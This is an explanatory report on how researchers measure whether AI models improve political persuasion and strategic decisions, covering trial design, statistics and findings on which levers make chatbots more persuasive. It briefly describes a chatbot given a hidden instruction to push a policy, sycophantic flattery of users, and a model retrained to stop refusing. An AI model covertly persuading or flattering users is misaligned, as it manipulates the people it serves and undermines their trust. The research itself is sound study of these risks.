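# Can AI models improve political persuasion and strategic decisions? How to test it and what the tests show

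## What uplift means and how it is measured

Uplift is the improvement in an outcome caused by having a large language model, compared with the best realistic alternative without one. Large language models are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that can write, answer questions and hold a conversation. Political campaigns can use them to persuade voters, and leaders can use them for advice. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

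A campaign that wants a city to approve a ballot measure, such as a tax for a tram line, could have a model write its leaflets, or put a chatbot online to talk with undecided voters. The outcome it cares about is votes. The chief executive of a manufacturing firm with money for one large investment could ask a model whether to build a second factory, buy a smaller rival or develop a new product. This is a strategic decision, meaning a commitment of resources that is hard to reverse, made under uncertainty, whose results come late.

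In both cases, uplift is the difference between the outcome with the model and the outcome without it, if everything else is the same. If 51% of voters would approve the tram tax when the campaign has the model, and 49% when it does not, the uplift is two percentage points. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes for any single election or factory, so they estimate uplift by comparing groups.

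The difference can also be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore avoids "uplift" as a main label, because the word implies improvement. It also lists conflicting uses of the term. The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. In 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute used it for help to people planning harm. OpenAI, when it used the word at all, meant the change from one model version to the next.

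### The choice of comparison

The uplift a study finds depends on what the model is compared with. If the alternative is no help at all, almost any competent leaflet will count as a gain. Comparing the model with web search excludes gains from facts that anyone could have looked up, and comparing it with a colleague excludes the benefit of talking the problem over. A hired professional, such as a political consultant or a strategy adviser, is a harder test because the model must beat help that people can already buy. A comparison with last year's model measures only what the newest release adds, which may be little even if AI as a whole has added a lot.

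Whether a chatbot shows uplift can depend on what it is compared with. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). The chatbots clearly changed opinions compared with a placebo, but had no advantage over a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement.

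Trials vary widely in what the comparison group can use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind. Some had limited the comparison group to basic internet search or tools without AI, while others had given it human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so even "unaided" programmers had some help from software. Web search is no longer a clear comparison either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now contain AI and return pages that AI wrote.

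Updating the comparison each year can hide how much risk has built up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a new model's added risk may be best judged against other models already available, but warns that total risk can then climb steeply while each step looks acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) leaves open whether the baseline should include a company's own current systems or only those of its competitors. A comparison with last year's model helps someone decide whether to buy the newest one, but finding out whether AI has changed elections requires a comparison with campaigns before AI.

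For the tram campaign and the chief executive, the best realistic alternative is whatever they would have used instead with the same time and money. That might be a volunteer with a word processor in a small town, or a full consultancy in a national race. The comparison should also include cost, because a model that persuades no better than an advertisement still helps if it costs less. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods, though they judged those methods much easier to scale.

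### From capability to outcome

A claim that a model provides uplift in winning a vote or picking the right factory is true only if five conditions all hold in sequence, so showing that the model is capable is not enough.

The model must be able to do the task, such as writing a message that would persuade a voter or judging which investment is more likely to make money. Researchers usually check this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with no human participants. Benchmarks are cheap and researchers can rerun them on every new release, but a high score does not mean that people who use the model will do better.

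People must then use the model for the task. Evidence that they do can come from records of what users ask and from field experiments, which are randomised studies carried out in people's ordinary activity. For persuasion, the voter has to take part as well as the campaign. Chen and colleagues use the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. A survey experiment gives paid participants a message or conversation inside a questionnaire, so it guarantees that they receive the message and measures only whether they accept it. Outside a survey, many people may never receive it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, with a hidden instruction to argue about one policy whenever it could do so naturally,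 and 40% of them never encountered the argument.

Next, the users' output must improve. A trial can test this by giving the model to some campaign writers or executives and not to others, then having graders score the leaflets or investment plans without knowing which were written with the model. But grades can mislead. According to earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite, how persuasive a message seems to a reader rarely matches how much it actually persuades people, and a well-written investment plan may still recommend the wrong factory.

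Uplift requires the outcome itself to improve. For persuasion, survey experiments measure opinions, and field experiments can follow people until they vote. The results of investments are much harder to measure. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, describes firm performance as a distant and noisy outcome, and some strategies have no results to measure because nobody carries them out. Researchers therefore use simulated companies instead, or tests of strategic foresight, which is accuracy in judging uncertain, important outcomes before they happen.

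Finally, the gain must remain when rivals have the same tool. If the tram's opponents buy the same model and both sides win over equally many voters, the result of the vote does not change, even though either side would have lost ground without the model. If three competing manufacturers are each advised to build a factory, and all do, the extra supply may push prices down until none of them profits. An ordinary trial cannot detect this because it compares individuals while the competition around them stays the same. A direct test would have to randomise whole elections or markets. Researchers mostly have theory and simulation instead. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes a paper by Neshenko and Ryall in which competing AI systems that learn from feedback may settle into a stable pattern where innovation stops.

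### How to read the numbers of a trial

Suppose the tram campaign randomly assigns 12,000 voters to three groups of 4,000. It invites the first group to talk with a chatbot about the tram, sends canvassers with a leaflet to the second, and does not contact the third. A week later, it asks all 12,000 whether they support the measure. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Voters assigned | Voters reached | Support | Effect of assignment | 95% confidence interval | Effect on those reached |
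|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 4,000 | 2,000 | 44% | +4 points | 1.8 to 6.2 | +8 points |
| Leaflet | 4,000 | 3,000 | 43% | +3 points | 0.8 to 5.2 | +4 points |
| No contact | 4,000 | none | 40% | | | |

Randomisation makes the groups alike on average in age, party and attitude to trams, and also in everything nobody recorded. Without it, the comparison would be nearly worthless, because voters who choose to chat with a tram campaign probably like trams already. Similarly, firms that buy AI early may be better run than other firms, so they might do better even without it.

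The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between people randomly given something and people not given it. For the chatbot it is 44 minus 40, or 4 points. A different sample of voters would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how large that chance variation typically is. For two percentages it is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is the share in favour and n the size of the group. Here it is 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the trial were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many people.

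Both the chatbot and the leaflet beat no contact, since neither interval includes zero. But the campaign was going to print leaflets anyway, so its uplift is the difference between the two, which is 1 point, with an interval from −1.2 to 3.2. The trial therefore does not show whether the chatbot works better than the leaflet. The data are consistent with no difference, but also with a true advantage of 3 points for the chatbot, which is enough to decide a close vote.

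The 4 points are an intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone assigned a treatment, including those who never received it. Half the chatbot group ignored the invitation. If an ignored invitation changes nobody's mind, the whole effect came from the other half, and dividing 4 by 0.5 gives 8 points among the people reached. The same calculation for the leaflet, 3 divided by 0.75, gives 4 points. The chatbot's effect is therefore twice the leaflet's per person reached, but only 1 point larger per person assigned. A campaign with a list of voters to win over should plan on the figure per person assigned. Velez and colleagues report that their hidden instruction had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations among everyone assigned it and 0.068 among those it reached.

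A standard deviation measures how widely a set of values varies. Dividing effects by it allows comparison between results on different scales, such as a five-point agreement question and a test of judgement. For a yes-or-no question with 40% in favour, the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49, so the chatbot's effect of 4 percentage points is about 0.08 standard deviations. When the original answers lie on a longer scale, there is no fixed conversion between percentage points and standard deviations. It depends on how many people are close to the cutoff between no and yes, because a small shift in opinion moves only those people across it.

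Many trials are too small to detect effects of this size. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, mostly in fields other than politics, had a median of 110 participants. Splitting 110 people into two equal groups gives a standard error of about 0.19 standard deviations, so an estimate would have to reach about 0.37 standard deviations for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. According to the evidence reviewed in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals.

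The same guidelines offer a useful template for checking claims. For the tram, it would read: "Among voters in this city, assignment to a chatbot conversation raised stated support by 4 points (1.8 to 6.2) after one week, compared with no contact." Any broader claim, such as one about other cities, newer models or actual votes, needs further evidence.

### Models alone, assisted people and skilled users

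A chief executive can take advice from a model or let it decide, and the two uses need different tests. *Can AI Do Strategy?* separates how well a system reasons about strategy from how much discretion an organisation grants it, which can range from an analyst's to a chief executive's. If executives alone pick the better investment in 60 of 100 test cases, the model alone in 75, and executives with the model in 70, then the model's uplift to the executives is ten cases, but the two together still get five fewer right than the model alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes from the experimental record that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone. A trial therefore needs all three groups. The same distinction applies to persuasion, where a model can draft a canvasser's script or talk to the voter itself.

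Averages also hide differences between users. A model might turn a poor leaflet writer into a decent one but do nothing for the best consultant in the state, or even slow the consultant down. For this reason, *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a system achieves uplift only if every type of user does better with it than alone. The most skilled users need a separate estimate, since national campaigns and large firms can already hire good people. But "skilled" can mean good at politics or business, or good at working with AI. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a complete novice but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning the tools. A trial run today can therefore understate how much the same model will help next year's users. Testing whether an effect differs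 between groups also takes about four times the sample needed to detect the effect itself.

Sycophancy and persuasive weakness in the models both affect uplift. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. A chief executive who already favours the factory may come away from a sycophantic model more confident but no better informed, so the user's satisfaction is poor evidence of uplift. Persuasive weakness is a model's failure to persuade the person it addresses, whether because it lacks the ability, declines to try or lacks credibility. This limits what a campaign can gain from the model. It also limits the value of the model's advice, since a correct warning about the factory does not help if the chief executive ignores it. The cause of the weakness matters for predicting future uplift, because a model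 that persuades badly only because its developer trained it to hold back could become much more persuasive after a change in training, with no gain in underlying ability.

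## Measuring how far an AI conversation moves political opinions

Researchers usually measure AI persuasion with a survey experiment that each participant completes in one sitting. To test the tram chatbot this way, they would recruit paid participants online and ask how strongly each agrees that the city should fund the line. They would randomly assign some to a conversation in which a model argues for the tram, and the rest to a control activity, such as a chat about an unrelated subject. Everyone would then answer the question again. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average second answers, adjusted for their first answers.

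The control group is necessary because people's answers change between two askings even when nobody argues anything. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from Canada's 2025 federal election. Among Mark Carney supporters who had said they were 100% likely to vote, the average stated likelihood fell by 1.2 points after a conversation with a model campaigning for Carney. People who start at the top of a scale can only stay there or fall, so any random variation in their second answers lowers the average, even if the model put nobody off voting.

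### Choices that change the result

The control group's activity determines what the measured effect includes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about a neutral topic. Both groups therefore typed to a partner, but only the treatment group encountered a political argument. Showing the control group an unrelated video is simpler, but the measured effect could then partly reflect the experience of chatting. A blank page controls for even less. The choice probably matters little for a question such as immigration policy, since there is no obvious way for any of these controls to change anyone's view.

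The measured effect is much larger when the control group hears the opposite case than when it has a neutral chat. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, every participant talked with a model that campaigned for one of two candidates, and the reported effect is the difference between the two groups. If each model moves people five points toward its own candidate, that difference is ten points, whereas a comparison with a neutral chat would show five.

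Researchers must also decide which side the model argues. If it argues the same side to everyone, many participants already agree and have little room to move. Having it argue against each participant's view usually produces a larger effect, but the result applies only to people who disagree with the side being argued. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the most persuasive set-up in a study of 19 models moved opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. The tram campaign would need the figure for people like those on its contact list.

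The choice of answer scale can also change the conclusion drawn from the same answers. Many experiments offer five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then recode the answers as yes or no, counting neutral as no. The yes/no version is easier to interpret and closer to a vote, but it misses anyone who moves from strong to mild disagreement. For example, Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements in 2025 and found almost identical results on the yes/no measure (p = 0.90). On the five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better, by 0.06 points (p = 0.018).

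### Seven models against campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), three members of the same team, repeated the comparison with newer models and 19,145 participants. Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. The immigration question was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Participants watched an unrelated video, watched a 43-second campaign video supporting eligibility, or talked with one of four models that argued for it.

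The models moved the yes/no measure by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the human campaign video. That made their effect 50% larger, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap (p < 0.001). On the five-point scale, the models moved opinions by 0.57 points and the video by 0.42, so the models' effect was 37% larger. Slightly more people dropped out of the chat groups than the others, but at most 2% of any group lacked a final answer, too few to account for the result.

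The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because its human result comes from an earlier study. The models argued against raising the federal minimum from $7.25 to $15 an hour and moved the yes/no measure by 13.6 points. A technical fault made the human campaign video appear as a blank page, so the researchers added the people who saw the blank page to the control group. In their earlier study, a 30-second advertisement had moved opinions by 9.7 points. The two samples differed in partisanship, ideology, age and sex, so the researchers reweighted the earlier sample to resemble the new one, which lowered the advertisement's estimated effect to 5.9 points.

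That adjustment accounts for about half of the models' apparent lead, which is 7.7 points with it and 3.9 without it. Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that both surveys recorded. It also normally makes an estimate less certain, yet here the standard error fell from 1.6 points to 0.8. The models still lead without the adjustment, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.5 to 7.3 points, only narrowly excludes zero.

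In November 2025 the researchers ran a second experiment on 6,157 people. The models argued against each participant's existing view, whichever side it was on, and there was no human comparison.

| Persuader | Tested | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
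| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign video | August 2025 | 13.5 | 5.9 (borrowed) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

*Effects on the yes/no measure compared with the control group, in percentage points.*

Claude models came first on both issues in both experiments. Grok 4 came last in three of the four comparisons, and in the fourth it beat GPT-4.1 on the yes/no measure but not on the five-point scale. The August and November figures are not comparable because the design changed. Grok 4 took part in both experiments, and its effect on immigration fell from 18.8 points to 12.0. In November, models were much more effective at winning over opponents of the two policies than at turning supporters against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents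 by 26.2 points and supporters by 11.8. This gap could reflect the arguments, the models or the people, because opponents and supporters were different participants.

The results contrast with the team's earlier study, which found no difference between an AI conversation and a video. In that study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved opinions on immigration by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher moved them by 0.35. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change to more capable models. That is plausible, but the conversations also changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a median of 281 words per conversation in the earlier study, while the models in August 2025 wrote 614. In the earlier study, the team also instructed the model to use simple language, listen actively and build rapport, but the new instructions left this out. Testing an old and a new model with the same instructions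 would separate these explanations.

Half of the new conversations used a plain instruction to persuade. The other half used the instruction that had worked best in the 19-model study, which was to rely on information. Averaged over all models, the information instruction gave no advantage. It reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, but slightly increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's, from 17.4 to 20.3. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Opinions moved furthest where the chatbot urged a specific action, such as calling a state representative. But a chatbot may suggest such a call only once the participant has begun to agree, so the tactic could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

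### Three elections and a ballot measure

Views of a well-known candidate may be harder to change than views of a policy. Lin and colleagues tested this in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Chen, Kalla and Le, Lin and colleagues used 12 models, none newer than GPT-4.5 and an early version of Grok 3.

Participants in the US experiment placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They chose the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. The researchers gave these answers to a model that could search the web and that they had randomly instructed to campaign for one of the candidates. After three rounds of messages, participants rated their preference again. The researchers had told them that the AI was neutral, an advantage an openly partisan chatbot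 would not have, and corrected this only afterwards.

| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in stated vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

*Each gap is the distance between people who talked with opposing campaigners. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and votes are in percentage points. Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard instructions.*

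The effect in the US was less than a third as large as in Canada or Poland, perhaps because few Americans were still undecided about Trump by late 2024. In Canada and Poland, the gap in preference shrank by more than half when the researchers told the models to avoid facts and evidence.

Effects on policy views were larger in the same team's experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. On a scale of 0 to 100, strong opponents who talked with a model arguing for the measure ended 14.8 points more supportive than opponents who had a control conversation. Strong supporters became 5.6 points less supportive after hearing the case against it. Among people with less extreme views, those who heard the case for the measure ended 22.7 points more supportive than those who heard the case against. Views on legalising cannabis hardly changed, which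 suggests that participants were responding to the argument about psychedelics rather than becoming more agreeable in general.

The fairest way to compare persuasion on candidates and policies is to look at opponents of each. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about a quarter of the 14.8-point shift among opponents of the ballot measure. But the ballot figure is based on only 99 people, and its confidence interval runs from 6.0 to 23.7 points. It also comes from a single, fairly unfamiliar proposal, and opinions on a long-running dispute such as abortion might shift less, as in the presidential race.

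### How many participants a trial needs

Detecting effects of such different sizes requires very different numbers of people. For two groups of n people each, with the outcome measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between their means is √(2/n). Researchers usually want an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval will exclude zero. This requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 to reach the threshold plus 0.84 to pass it in 80% of trials. If the effect is d standard deviations, then d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so each group needs about 16/d² people.

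At the end of their eight-week field experiment, Velez and colleagues gave some participants a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. By the rule, detecting an effect of that size takes 16/0.36², or about 125 people per group. Detecting the hidden instruction's effect of 0.034 standard deviations would take about 13,800.

Measuring opinions beforehand reduces these sample sizes, because people's first answers predict much of the variation in their second. If the first answers explain a share R² of that variation, the required sample falls to about (1 − R²) of its original size. In the US election experiment, the statistical model explained 94% of the variation in final preferences, almost all of it through the first answers. At that level, 13,800 people per group would fall to about 860. For people with less extreme views on the ballot measure,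 the share was 49%, which would only halve the sample.

The same rule shows that the experiment was too small to rank the models reliably on immigration. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 differed by 3.6 percentage points on that issue, or about 0.07 standard deviations. Separating them reliably would take about 3,000 people per model, before any reduction in the required sample, and the experiment had about 1,000. The main reason to rank Claude above Grok is therefore that the result recurred across issues and experiments. The order of the models between them is uncertain.

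### Whether beating an advertisement means beating a campaign

In the immigration experiment, the campaign video lasted 43 seconds, while the chat could last up to 500 seconds and typically ran to seven turns. Participants therefore spent much more time with the models than with the video, and the models could also answer objections. The experiment shows that a conversation with a model persuades more than a short video among people paid to complete either one, but not how much of the advantage comes from the model and how much from the extra time.

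Comparisons with advertisements from other experiments are even less exact. Bailey and Torres describe the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters as roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Chen, Kalla and Le object to such comparisons because the participants and settings differ. Their objection also applies to their own borrowed minimum-wage figure.

A campaign also has to get people's attention, which an experiment pays for. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement sent the chatbot at least two messages. Unskippable video advertisements avoid this problem, though people watch them less attentively at home than in a survey. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain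 in ordinary use. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

This discount strongly affects the team's estimate that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than ordinary campaign methods. To be cautious, the researchers assumed that the video would keep only 1% of its survey effect, the lowest figure any expert gave, and that the chatbot would keep all of its own. If the video kept 14%, its cost per persuaded voter would fall from $100 to about $7, compared with at least $48 for the chatbot, so the video could be the better purchase for a campaign even if the chatbot was more persuasive in a survey.

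### Human persuaders in the same chat window

A fairer test of the model would replace the video with a trained canvasser who types in the same chat window, about the same issue, to the same kind of participant. If the canvasser moved opinions as far as the model did, the model's advantage over advertisements would come from conversation in general. If the model moved them further, it would be adding something a campaign could not get by hiring people to send messages.

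Hackenburg and colleagues ran this comparison between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants in Britain discussed one of ten policy questions with a partner, without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. All the human persuaders except the members of the public could win up to £1,000.

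| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect compared with neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | A further eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

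*Effects are in points on a 0–100 agreement scale.*

The models were more persuasive than every group, and none of the 275 people in the public, tournament and debater groups had an estimated effect above the models' average. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by one point, which could be chance.

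The coached debaters matched the AI models only when the researchers limited the models to human message length and reply speed. Without those limits, the models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took about 95 seconds to reply. With the limits, the gap in persuasion was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted test helps explain why the models win, but it is the wrong comparison for measuring uplift, because a campaign with a fast chatbot has no reason to slow it down.

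The result applies most directly to a campaign that would otherwise hire people to text voters, but even compared with a texting team, the human persuaders were at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, so persuaders could not paste in prepared answers as a texting team might. They also could not type while waiting for a reply. Canvassers who normally work face to face could not use their voice or presence, and all the persuaders were strangers to the people they addressed. Because no canvasser could use a model to draft replies, the experiment compares AI with people working without AI and does not test how well the two would do together.

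## Finding what makes a model more persuasive

The tram campaign could try to improve its chatbot by paying for a larger model, writing better instructions, giving the model each voter's details, or having someone train it to persuade. The campaign cannot find out which of these works by comparing the models on sale, because those models differ in size, training and style all at once.

Researchers separate the causes by randomising each one independently. For example, the campaign could flip one coin to decide whether a voter talks to a large or a small model, and a second to decide whether the model sees the voter's details. Both models then talk to the same mix of voters and see their details equally often, so the difference in their average persuasive effect comes from the models alone. The same experiment also measures how much the details help, and whether they help one model more than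 the other.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that used this design in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers count 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different individuals. Each participant rated one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomised the model, any extra persuasion training, its instructions and its access to the participant's personal details. The newest models were GPT-4.5, Grok 3 beta and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

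| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, with post-training held constant | | 1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.50 |
| Reward modelling, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward modelling, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, open models | | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to use information | 8.3 | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
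| Personal details | 8.5 | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 |

*Points on the 0–100 agreement scale, from the 19-model study. Brackets show 95% intervals where the study's main text gives them.*

### Size and post-training

Post-training teaches a model that predicts text to follow instructions or pursue a chosen aim. Companies do it differently and mostly in secret, so a large commercial model may persuade better than a small one for reasons unrelated to size. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers took open models, which anyone can download and retrain, and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The models had between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Persuasion rose by 1.83 points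 for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model.

Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, size made no reliable difference (0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85). GPT-4.5 took an estimated five times as much computation to train as GPT-4o, yet it moved opinions by 10.5 points, less than the 11.8 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than the 3.2 points that the study's overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers attribute that difference to post-training, assuming that both versions are the same size, which outsiders can only estimate.

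The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this had no clear effect. Reward modelling was more successful. The researchers trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict how much a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

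Since this method only selects among replies the chatbot can already write, the gain depends on how much those replies differ and how well the scores predict persuasion. It raised the persuasive effect of open models by about a third, but that of commercial models by only about 6%. The researchers suggest that commercial models gained less because their replies are more uniform. The paper's headline figure for post-training, a gain of up to 51%, is a maximum. Hackenburg and colleagues report a gain of about that size for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, whose persuasive effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9.

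*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) later found the opposite pattern in an experiment where 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Training a version of Llama 3.1 8B to imitate persuasive arguments raised its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments produced no detectable further increase.

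This is weak evidence that imitation works in general. The researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, so the later training on ordinary arguments may mainly have repaired its writing. They did not register their analysis in advance, and their results are hard to reconcile. GPT-4 and a neutral text changed opinions by almost the same amount on average, but in a supplementary analysis GPT-4 changed them more than the neutral text did at low, middle and high starting opinions.

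### Instructions, personal details and conversation

The 19-model study compared eight sets of instructions. The plain version, which told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, which is the 27% gain reported in the paper's abstract. The next-best instruction moved opinions 1.4 points more than the plain version.

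Two techniques from research on human persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. In moral reframing, the persuader ties a position to the listener's own values, and in deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. Both may still work when people use them, since the experiment tested only how well models carried them out in a short text chat.

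Personal details helped very little, adding no more than one point by any method. The researchers tried adding the participant's initial opinion and reasons to the model's instructions. They also used this information, along with facts such as age and party, in both kinds of persuasion training. A model in conversation already learns about the voter from what the voter types, so the experiment measures only what supplying extra details adds. The results don't show whether targeting helps more in written messages, where the voter cannot reply.

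Some much larger figures for personalisation come from comparisons in which two things differ at once. Dalmiere and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion when comparing GPT-4 using personal information with humans who had none. That increase combines the effects of using the information and of replacing a human with a model.

A single chat also cannot show whether a model that remembers its user gains influence over time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's model received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire, and the third group's had no personal information. As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the model and rated it as more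 competent and useful. Personalisation made no significant difference to any of these trends.

At first, people with personalised models were less willing to take the advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with the memory model and 0.41 with the profile model. The memory model's memory was empty on the first day, so its instructions to personalise probably caused the lower willingness, rather than any knowledge of the user. Willingness then rose in every group, and the profile group made up about half of its shortfall by the fifth day.

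For the tram campaign, these results suggest that repeated contact may matter more than a detailed voter file. But the experiment randomised only personalisation. Everyone had five conversations, so the rise over time has no comparison group and could partly reflect growing familiarity with the task. The model was also giving personal advice and was not instructed to change anyone's politics.

Having a conversation instead of reading a written message increased persuasion more than personal details or the information instruction did. Chatting with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions about 50% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. As with the campaign videos, some of the gap may come from the extra time and material rather than the exchange itself.

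### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the most effective changes work by leading the model to make more factual claims. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. These are claims someone could look up, such as the number of passengers on another city's tram. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers reviewed a sample. Their claim counts correlated with the automated counts at 0.87, and their accuracy scores correlated with the automated scores at 0.84.

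Instructions that led models to make more claims also made them more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The average correlation was 0.77, but its interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight instructions to compare.

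The number of claims explains the gain from reward modelling less well. In the open models, reward modelling added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Unless a claim adds much more in a conversation that contains few of them, the reward model must also have been selecting replies that were better in other ways, such as being clearer or more relevant.

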